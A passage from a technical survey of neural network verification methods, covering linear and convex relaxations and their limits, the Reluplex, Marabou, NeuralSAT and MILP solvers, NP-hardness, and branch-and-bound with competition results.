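An upper bound comes from (u_p − p)(q − l_q) in the same way. The largest error of such a bound is the width of p's range times the width of q's, so doubling both widths quadruples it.

Softmax turns scores s1, s2 and so on into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for s1 is exp(s1) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. A tool can bound the exponential, the sum, the division and the final product in turn, but the bounds depend on how the formula is written. If two scores each range from −1 to 1, bounding the top and bottom of the fraction separately gives a weight of up to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. This happens because exp(s1) appears in both places and is treated as if it could take two different values at once. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) removes the repetition and gives the correct maximum, 0.88. Even then, separate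 ranges for the two weights would allow both to be 0.88, although they have to add up to 1.

Several tools now handle these operations. Ladner and colleagues list Transformers, trigonometric functions and max pooling (taking the largest of a group of values) among those that α,β-CROWN supports. But mistakes are easy to make. Brix and colleagues report that the tool Marabou gave unsound results on vision Transformers in the 2024 competition because it passed the problem to a general optimisation program that could return "no counterexample" when one existed.

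Errors also build up with depth, and Salman and colleagues give two reasons. First, each neuron's relaxation depends on its computed range, so loose bounds in one layer loosen the next layer's relaxations, as happened with the neuron r above. Second, the relaxation uses a separate range for each neuron in a layer, so it allows combinations of values that cannot occur. Large weights magnify these errors. If the next layer multiplied r by 10, a quantity that is always zero would appear to reach 10.

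### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear program takes more computing time than CROWN but can give tighter bounds, because it can use the whole triangle where CROWN uses just one lower line. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU (convex means that the line between any two points in the region stays inside it). Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, can never beat the best bound obtainable from these triangles, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve a related problem, the Lagrangian dual.

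The barrier applies even to the small network. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5 where the ReLU gives 1. The relaxation therefore allows y = 3, so no choice of slopes or solver can give an upper bound below 3 on this relaxation.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers computed the best triangle bound for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They had to solve a linear program for every hidden neuron, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε to each pixel. An attack gives a lower limit on this share, and a verifier gives an upper limit by counting the images it cannot verify.

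| Training | ε | Attack: at least | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle bound: at most | Fast linear bound: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To have tight linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

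The exact solver's column helps distinguish weak attacks from weak proofs. For the network trained on attacked images, at ε = 0.1, the solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, while the best triangle bound was 61.59%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust, but no method subject to the barrier could prove it. Solving the relaxation optimally, rather than with a fast approximation, lowered the bound by about 10 percentage points. The gap between the solver's bound and the triangle bound was much smaller for the network whose training had favoured tight bounds, so the barrier's practical effect depends heavily on the network.

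A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify. For digit networks trained normally or on attacked images, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that an attack found to succeed. The comparison used only ten images per dataset. The true gap could also be smaller, because an attack may miss the smallest harmful change.

### What interval arithmetic can never prove

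The barrier concerns networks that are already trained. Developers cannot always avoid it by building a network that both behaves well and is easy to bound. For interval arithmetic, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this is sometimes impossible, even with three data points.

The network must give a negative output at the points −2 and 2 on a line and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can also require the correct sign at every distance below 1 from each point. A network with a single hidden layer can meet this requirement, but there is no ReLU network of any size or shape for which interval arithmetic can prove all of these cases.

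The proof uses the boundaries at −1 and 1. The output has to be positive between them and negative just outside, and since it changes continuously, it must be exactly 0 at both. The paper's main theorem is that when two inputs share an output, there is a smaller range strictly between them for which the bounds from interval arithmetic include that output. So for some range strictly between −1 and 1, the computed bounds include 0, and interval arithmetic cannot prove that the network's outputs there are positive, even though they all are.

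This result is compatible with earlier work by Baader, Mirman and Vechev, though the two seem to conflict. The earlier work, as summarised by Baader and colleagues, showed that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct up to any chosen error. The impossibility result requires a proof for every distance below 1. At a fixed distance of 0.99, the function can stay a little away from zero, so a small enough error does no harm. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why provably robust classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. But robustness tests normally use a radius fixed in advance, so the three-point theorem alone can't account for that gap. The approximation result shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't make it easy to find.

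For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at fixed distances. Suppose neighboring points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and the proof must hold out to a distance ρ from each point, where ρ is at most 1. No such network allows an interval proof for ⌈2/ρ⌉ + 5 or more points. When ρ is 0.5, the limit is reached at nine points.

Triangle bounds can do more than interval bounds, but they have a similar limit. Baader and colleagues show that any convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a ReLU network on which the triangle bounds are exact. With two inputs, this fails even for max(x, y), the larger of the two, because every ReLU network that computes it has some input box on which the triangle bounds are not exact.

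### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only the range of its own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets around it by relaxing the ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it, so the bounds depend on all the neuron's inputs and not just on their weighted sum. In the example, this gives the bounds h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which add up to y ≤ 2 and prove the property. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea surpassed the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

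Multi-neuron relaxations instead enclose several ReLUs in one convex region. In the example, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond in which |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Over this diamond the two ReLUs together satisfy

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

Separate triangles gave x1 + 2, so the joint bound is tighter by 1. This improvement depends on restricting z1 and z2 to the diamond. If the tool used only the separate ranges of z1 and z2, each from −2 to 2, it would have to allow both to equal 2, and the joint region would be no better than two triangles. The joint inequality is also a cutting plane, which is an inequality that removes impossible combinations from a relaxation. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes during its search.

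Larger groups of neurons require more computation because their joint region is more complicated. Even unlimited computation would not make this approach complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied an ideal method that encloses each layer in the smallest possible convex region, and found that the gap between its bounds and the network's true output range can still be arbitrarily large.

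Their example has a first layer whose two outputs, u1 and u2, can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but has a minimum of 1 over the points the first layer can produce. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less when the true minimum is 1. The small network avoids this problem only because nothing nonlinear follows its two ReLUs. Mao and colleagues extend the result to methods that treat any fixed number of layers together, and to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

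They also give two ways to recover exact bounds. The first adds ReLUs that make the network's function easier to enclose without changing it, but this method cannot work in general for triangle relaxations. The second divides the input set into convex pieces and bounds each one separately. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than triangle relaxations do.

Splitting on the neurons works the same way. Once the signs of z1 and z2 are fixed, neither ReLU is unstable, and y is 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the property holds in every case. This small network has four cases, but a network with 300 unstable neurons has up to 2^300.

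## Exact checking with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Exact solvers are complete because they could settle any query by trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. But 300 unstable neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations, which is far too many to try, so useful solvers are designed to settle a query after trying only a small share of them.

Both kinds of solver first turn the query into a list of constraints. Each linear layer contributes equations, X and U contribute inequalities, and each ReLU contributes the condition h = max(0, z). Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample. SMT solvers decide whether a logical formula over, for example, linear arithmetic can be satisfied, and they work on this list directly. Mixed-integer solvers replace each ReLU condition with linear inequalities and a variable that must be 0 or 1.

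### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Without the ReLU conditions, the constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, solves them quickly. Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") runs simplex while some ReLU conditions are still violated and fixes the violations along the way.

Simplex keeps a current value and a pair of bounds for every variable, along with a table of equations called the tableau. Each row expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic variables from the equations. To change a basic variable directly, it first solves that variable's row for a non-basic variable, which swaps their roles. This swap is called a pivot. The equations hold at every step, but variables may temporarily lie outside their bounds. If a basic variable is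 out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row can move it back toward them without leaving its own bounds, the linear constraints have no solution.

Katz and colleagues work through an example whose equations are those of the absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Three helper variables, which must all equal 0, encode the network:

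a1 = z1 − x

a2 = z2 + x

a3 = y − h1 − h2

Every variable starts at 0, and the search goes as follows:

1. The output y must be at least 0.5, so the solver sets it to 0.5. This makes a3 equal to 0.5. The solver pivots a3 with h1 and resets a3 to 0, which makes h1 equal to 0.5.
2. All variables are now within their bounds, but h1 is 0.5 while z1 is 0, so the first ReLU condition fails. The solver raises z1 to 0.5 to match. This makes a1 equal to 0.5.
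3. It pivots a1 with x and resets a1 to 0. Now x is 0.5, which makes a2 equal to 0.5.
4. It pivots a2 with z2 and resets a2 to 0. Now z2 is −0.5 and h2 is 0, as the second ReLU requires.

The search stops at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and it never had to consider separately whether either ReLU was active.

In step 2 the solver changed a ReLU's input z to match its output h, but it can instead set h to max(0, z). Either repair may break another constraint, so the solver can keep making repairs for a long time without reaching an answer. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a threshold chosen by experiment. One branch adds z ≥ 0 and h = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The search must end because there are finitely many ReLUs to split on.

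A split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. For example, a solver can check whether y can reach 2.5 in the two-input network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2. If the first ReLU is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so the solver doesn't need to split on the second ReLU. If the first is active, the solver splits on the second. Then y equals h1 if the second is inactive and 2x1 if it is active, and both are at most 2. The solver has therefore proved that y cannot reach 2.5 by checking three cases instead of four.

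The saving was far larger on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others as active or inactive. Reluplex made 52,080 splits across 42 networks to prove property 3 (no "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach), or about 1,240 per network, compared with 2^300 conceivable combinations.

Reluplex can also undo several splits at once. If it finds contradictory bounds after eight nested splits, but the first five already imply the contradiction, it can discard the last three without exploring their other branches.

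The Reluplex paper compares Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each solver had four hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers settled none of the queries and the other two settled two each. Gurobi settled three in about a second each and timed out on the five that required case splits. Reluplex settled all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that none exists.

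Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but the program that produced these results used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The program checked for rounding errors every 5,000 pivots, though Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### The aircraft queries in 2017 and 2026

In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total for its 41 proofs of property 1, which sets an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score. It timed out on property 7, which concerns a single network.

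The 2026 competition included all ten properties, as 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant. Judging by their order, the first 45 queries in the published list of run times appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks, and PyRAT proved each of these in under three seconds.

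The machines were different, so these figures do not measure progress in algorithms alone. PyRAT's machine had a graphics processor. But nnenum, an exact tool that ran on ordinary processors, also proved all 139 of the properties that hold, so graphics processors cannot fully explain the difference. The three leading tools compute bounds of the kind described in the previous section and split where the bounds are too loose, instead of using Reluplex's repair procedure.

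### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. Its developers had changed most of the procedure by version 2.0, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*.

Marabou speeds up splits by adding a variable s = h − z, with s ≥ 0, for each ReLU. The ReLU condition holds exactly when h or s is zero. The solver makes the ReLU active by lowering the upper bound on s to 0, or inactive by lowering the upper bound on h to 0. A split therefore changes only a bound, whereas before it could add an equation and force the solver to rebuild the tableau. In the developers' measurements, this change more than halved the simplex engine's running time.

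Another change is to work on all the ReLUs together instead of repairing one at a time. At each stage of the search, a procedure called DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero. A natural measure of one ReLU's violation is the smaller of h and s. In the two-input network, the triangle relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 at an input where z1 = z2 = 1. Each s is then 0.5 and the total violation is 1, so this is not a real run of the network. If a solution exists, DeepSoI provably converges to it. When the total does not reach zero, the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure in their experiments.

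Marabou 2.0 also runs CROWN-style bound propagation every time a split changes the bounds, and uses the tighter bounds in its search. Bound propagation is incomplete on its own, but here it speeds up a complete search. When Marabou proves that a property holds, it can also produce a proof certificate that a separate program can check.

Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints alongside the network, so it can handle properties that do not fit a standard query file. For example, researchers used it to check that users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles the researchers examined and found violations for some.

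### NeuralSAT and learned clauses

Reluplex uses the reason for a contradiction to determine how many splits to undo. Modern SAT solvers, which decide formulas made only of true/false variables, also store that reason as a new constraint, or clause. NeuralSAT applies this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, to neural networks.

The solver represents each ReLU by a true/false variable that is true when the ReLU is active. One component assigns these variables, and another uses bounds on the network and linear programming to check whether any input in X can produce that combination. If none can, the solver identifies which assignments caused the conflict and adds a clause that prevents them from occurring together again.

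In the two-input example, the branch with the first ReLU active and the second inactive fails because y equals h1, which cannot exceed 2. The failure does not depend on the first ReLU being active, so the solver can learn "the second ReLU is active", which holds in every branch. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, a learned clause that forbids one combination of states for two neurons rules out a quarter of all 2^300 cases, including cases the solver has not reached.

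NeuralSAT came fourth of 13 tools in the regular track of the 2026 competition, settling 2,637 of 3,373 queries. Its developers did not tune its parameters for individual benchmarks. The organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, 86 of them on safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence boxes. Because this count does not separate wrong verdicts from missing or invalid counterexamples, it is not evidence of 94 false proofs. Marzari and colleagues classify both Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete for queries about a single decision, but this describes the methods, and an implementation of a sound method can still have bugs.

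### A 0/1 variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has linear constraints and a linear objective, but some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z certainly lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The condition h = max(0, z) is then equivalent to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), h ≤ uδ, δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 1 (the active case), the third inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If δ = 0 (the inactive case), the last inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then forces z ≤ 0. The third inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l.

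In the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. Maximising y = h1 + h2 means finding the best of four settings:

| δ1 | δ2 | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2x1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is exactly 2, whereas the triangle relaxation gave 3. Besides a yes-or-no answer, a MILP solver thus gives the worst output that the network can produce on X and an input that produces it.

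The solver doesn't normally try all the settings. It begins by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. For a single ReLU this relaxation is exactly the triangle, so the starting bound is 3. To prove that y stays below 2.5, the solver fixes δ1. With δ1 = 0 the relaxed maximum is 2, which finishes that branch. With δ1 = 1 the maximum is still 3, so the solver fixes δ2 as well and gets 2 in both cases. The proof takes five linear programs.

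Now suppose the solver had only the loose bounds l = −100 and u = 100. The encoding would still be exact, because every true value of z lies in that range. But the relaxed maximum would start at 101 and would still be 51 with δ1 = 0, so that branch would need another split too. A solver that used these bounds as given would have to check all four settings and solve seven linear programs. In a network with hundreds of neurons, such loose bounds can remove nearly all the savings. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude inputs that can occur. With u = 0.5, the encoding would give an incorrect maximum of 1.

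Tight bounds can also remove a δ. The neuron r = ReLU(y − 2) from the previous section looked unstable, so it would need its own δ. With the bound y ≤ 2, the solver can replace r with 0.

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake developed this approach to robustness in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). α,β-CROWN uses their formulation on smaller networks, after tightening l and u with α-CROWN. Marabou has a similar mode that simplifies the query, computes bounds and then passes the entire problem to Gurobi. Its developers added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own solver tend to do well on different queries.

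A MILP can also restrict inputs to whole numbers. For a network that reads a Go board, this rules out counterexamples that contain a fraction of a stone, which a continuous range from 0 to 1 would allow.

### Why some queries must be hard

Each of these methods can still take exponential time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence for a "yes" answer can be checked quickly. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP for which a fast method would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

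The answer to a verification query is "yes" if a counterexample exists, and running the network on that input confirms it. A list of which ReLUs are active also serves as evidence, since a linear program can use it to find a counterexample quickly. The list avoids having to write down an arbitrary real-valued input, which could have infinitely many digits.

The harder half of the proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a query. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and asks whether some choice of 0 or 1 for each variable makes every clause true. For a clause with the terms q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

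1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where a negated variable enters as 1 − x. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all c clauses. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the sum reaches c exactly when the formula is true.

However, the network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If every variable were 0.5, the three terms of each clause would add up to 1.5 and every clause would count as true, even in a formula that has no solution. The query therefore has to reject intermediate values. Katz and colleagues give a gadget for this, but it does not work as stated. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires a result between 0 and ε, which allows x = 0.5 because the result is then 0.

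The proof is easy to repair. The expression

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. A second output adds up this expression for all v variables, and the query requires the sum to be at most 0. Then the query has a solution exactly when the formula does, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

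This network needs only one hidden layer. Each clause takes one ReLU and each variable takes two, because x can pass through the layer as max(0, x). A formula with c clauses and v variables therefore needs c + 2v hidden units. The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark have the same number, along with v inputs and two outputs. Edoardo Manino built the benchmark from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that a single hidden layer is enough to make reachability NP-hard.

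Half of Manino's formulas have a solution and half do not, and the answers are known in advance, so the benchmark also reveals verifiers' mistakes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, answered all 100 queries correctly. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs. Formulas with 100 variables are small for SAT solvers, so a perfect score here does not contradict the hardness result.

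### Hardness in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and queries. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier has some queries on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. These need not include the queries engineers care about, and the result does not establish how large a network must be before this growth becomes a problem. Queries about a single run of a ReLU network are still decidable, whereas some questions about a policy that runs for unbounded time are not.

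The difficulty of exact checking also depends on the number of inputs. The 3-SAT construction needs a separate input for every variable. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a line in the plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, few enough for a solver to check them all. This count does not apply to ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers, but it helps explain why splitting on the inputs can work well there. When Marabou divides a query among several processors, it splits on the input ranges by default if there are ten inputs or fewer, and on the ReLUs otherwise. A Go position, with 361 points, is far above that limit.

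Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network so that stable neurons become unstable but its outputs don't change, which makes the same property harder to prove. Some queries about trained networks are still too hard for the best tools. When Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify, 2,994 queries were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

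Whether an exact solver is worth using depends on how many queries faster methods leave unsettled. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, runs an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, so the other 94 needed an exact method. Although the malware classifiers in the MalBeWare benchmark have roughly 8 to 115 times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 queries there, leaving only one for an exact solver.

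An exact solver is a good choice when the network is small or has few unstable neurons on X, attacks and bounds have both failed, and the answer is worth hours of computation. It also suits users who need the true worst case instead of an upper limit on it. For a large network with thousands of unstable neurons, a solver that relies on general linear programming may not finish even its first few cases.

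## Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a query into cases, bounds each one with a fast method such as CROWN, and splits only the undecided cases again. Each case takes so little computation that a tool can process millions of them. α,β-CROWN and many other leading verifiers work this way.

### The loop

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give an algorithm for this search. For a property of the form "y stays below a limit", it amounts to the following loop, which starts with the whole query as its only case:

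1. Compute an upper bound on y for each new case.
2. Discard every case whose bound is below the limit. If no cases remain, the property holds.
3. In each remaining case, find the input at which the linear bound is largest and run the network on it. If the output reaches the limit, that input is a counterexample and the search stops.
4. Choose a case and an unstable neuron in it.
5. Split the case in two, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and go back to step 1.

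The two-input network from the previous sections, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the loop at work on the property that y stays below 2.5. The first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which is too high. It is largest at x1 = 1, where the network outputs 2, so step 3 finds no counterexample. (With a limit of 1.9, the search would have ended here.) The tool then splits on z1 = x1 + x2:

- If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This case is closed.
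- If z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2, and y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, which can still reach 3.

Splitting the open case on z2 = x1 − x2 lowers the bound to 2 in both halves, so all three cases are closed and the property holds. The mixed-integer solver built the same tree, but it had to solve a linear program for each of the five bounds.

### Carrying a split into the bound

Plain CROWN replaces a split ReLU with the correct linear piece, but it still takes the maximum over the whole input box, including inputs that the split has ruled out. Suppose the upper bound is 2x1 + x2 in a case where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Over the box, this expression can reach 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, but that point violates the split.

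β-CROWN adds the split to the bound through a multiplier, β ≥ 0. Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) can't lower the expression, and so

2x1 + x2 ≤ (2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2 ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

The bound is 3 when β = 0, the same as CROWN's, and 1 when β = 1, which is the true maximum under the split. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tool can tune β with the same kind of gradient search it uses for the slopes α, and can stop the search at any time.

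In a deeper network, every split neuron has its own multiplier. The tool adds that multiplier's term when the backward pass reaches the neuron's layer, then carries it back to the input with the other terms. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best α and β together give the same bound as a linear program with the split conditions.

The multipliers also help detect cases that contain no inputs. If one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ −0.5, adding β(x − 0.5) and β(−x − 0.5) to an upper bound lowers it by β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can fall without limit, which proves that no input satisfies both splits. CROWN can miss such contradictions without the multipliers, so the search would need a linear program to be complete. Wang and colleagues show that adding the multipliers makes the search sound and complete.

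The experiments included 100 robustness queries for a small classifier of colour photographs, with a one-hour limit on each query. An earlier verifier that used CROWN without multipliers timed out on 17% of the queries, while β-CROWN with a simple branching rule timed out on 6%.

### Cutting planes

A tighter bound can make some splits unnecessary. The cutting plane from the earlier section on bounds, h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1, proves without any splits that the example's output is at most 2. GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits.

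The cuts have to come from somewhere. One source is a mixed-integer solver, which generates them as part of its own search. BICCOS derives them from cases that the tool has already closed. Suppose it has closed the case in which neurons a and c are active and b is inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, so with δ = 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, every counterexample satisfies

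δa + (1 − δb) + δc ≤ 2.

The tool can use this inequality in all the other cases, much as NeuralSAT uses its learned clauses.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on several image classifiers. On one digit classifier, β-CROWN verified 71% of the test images, GCP-CROWN with solver cuts 71.5%, and BICCOS 76%. No method could have verified more than 76.5%, because the network misclassified the remaining images or attacks succeeded on them. On a larger photograph classifier, the three methods verified 47%, 49.5% and 51%, out of a possible 65%, so cuts still left many images undecided.

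### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A tool can also split the input box. In the example, it might split the range of x1 into −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Recomputing the neurons' ranges in each slice gives upper bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, so three cases are again enough. Splitting on x2 instead takes four cases of equal width.

Input splits tighten the ranges of many neurons at once, but they work less well when the property holds by a narrow margin. Proving that y stays below 2.01 by repeatedly halving x1 takes nine slices, whereas the three neuron cases above still suffice because their bounds are exactly 2. Proving that y never exceeds 2 by slicing on x1 alone would never finish, because the bound for the last slice is always slightly above 2.

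Which kind of split is practical usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once gives 32 boxes, while halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph gives 2^3072. When splitting on neurons, the maximum number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable, and it falls by a factor of 1,024 if tighter bounds stabilise ten more ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues therefore split inputs for ACAS Xu and other networks with few inputs, and neurons for image classifiers.

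Functions other than ReLU have no natural split at zero. GenBaB, another component of α,β-CROWN, can split a neuron at any point s into z ≤ s and z ≥ s, so the tool bounds the curve over a smaller range. It also applies to products, where halving the range of one factor halves the largest possible error of the linear bounds. Unlike with ReLUs, finitely many splits may not settle the query, because a smooth curve never becomes exactly linear, however small the range.

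### Removing what is already proved

β-CROWN usually computes the ranges of the hidden neurons once, at the start, and afterwards updates only those of the neurons it splits. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing all of them in every case took too long. Most relaxations therefore stay as loose as they were for the whole input set.

Clip-and-Verify tightens them by reusing linear bounds that the tool has computed. In the example, the first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2. This is below 2.5 wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Once the tool shrinks the box to that range, the new bound is 2.4, which proves the property without splitting.

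Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the result is always a box. Sometimes the box can't shrink, as when the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of the example's input square but the smallest box around the remaining half is still the whole square. Complete clipping instead uses a multiplier β to apply the condition directly to the bound on a chosen neuron. For a single condition, the best β is either zero or a value that makes one of the input coefficients zero. For 2x1 + x2, one coefficient becomes zero at β = 1 and the other at β = 2, and both values give the correct maximum of 1. The tool therefore only has to sort a short list. When there are several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

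The table gives results for three benchmarks on which the tool splits inputs: lsnc (neural controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems). Each time is the total for all the properties proved.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Reduction | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 96.3% | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
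| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 78.6% | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 51.8% | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Reducing the number of cases did not always reduce the time. On nn4sys, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it does more work in each case. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so comparing the two kinds of clipping is more reliable than comparing either with no clipping.

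The method also works with other activation functions. On a small vision Transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61%. It also reduced the number of cases by nearly 45% and the time per verified property by about half.

### Choosing the next split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron leaves the bounds for both new cases almost as loose as before. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the cases each would create, and picks the best. A third approach picks the split with a trained graph neural network, whose input is the network being verified, represented as a graph of connected neurons.

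Wang and colleagues collected results for all three rules using the same bounding method, Lagrangian decomposition, which bounds the network layer by layer on a graphics processor. Each of the three photograph classifiers had 100 queries, and the table shows averages per query.

| Classifier | BaBSR | Graph neural network | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 195,480 branches, 808 s | 67,938 branches, 662 s | 38,239 branches, 309 s |
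| Wide | 74,203 branches, 506 s | 17,896 branches, 280 s | 11,214 branches, 166 s |
| Deep | 12,723 branches, 266 s | 1,990 branches, 95 s | 368 branches, 10.5 s |

The learned rule needed far fewer branches than BaBSR, and FSB needed even fewer without any training. The times came from different research groups and one competition, so branch counts are the fairer comparison. FSB also takes time to test candidates. With β-CROWN's bounds on the Deep classifier, it used a fifth as many branches as BaBSR (41 against 205) but saved less than half a second per query.

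A tool also has to decide which open case to examine next. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, draws on earlier work that uses Monte Carlo tree search for exploration. The nodes of such a search tree are cases instead of board positions. The tool can find a counterexample sooner by balancing cases that look likely to contain one against cases it has rarely visited. If the property is true, the tool must close every case, so a better order doesn't reduce the number of cases unless the search also chooses the splits.

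### Verification as a game

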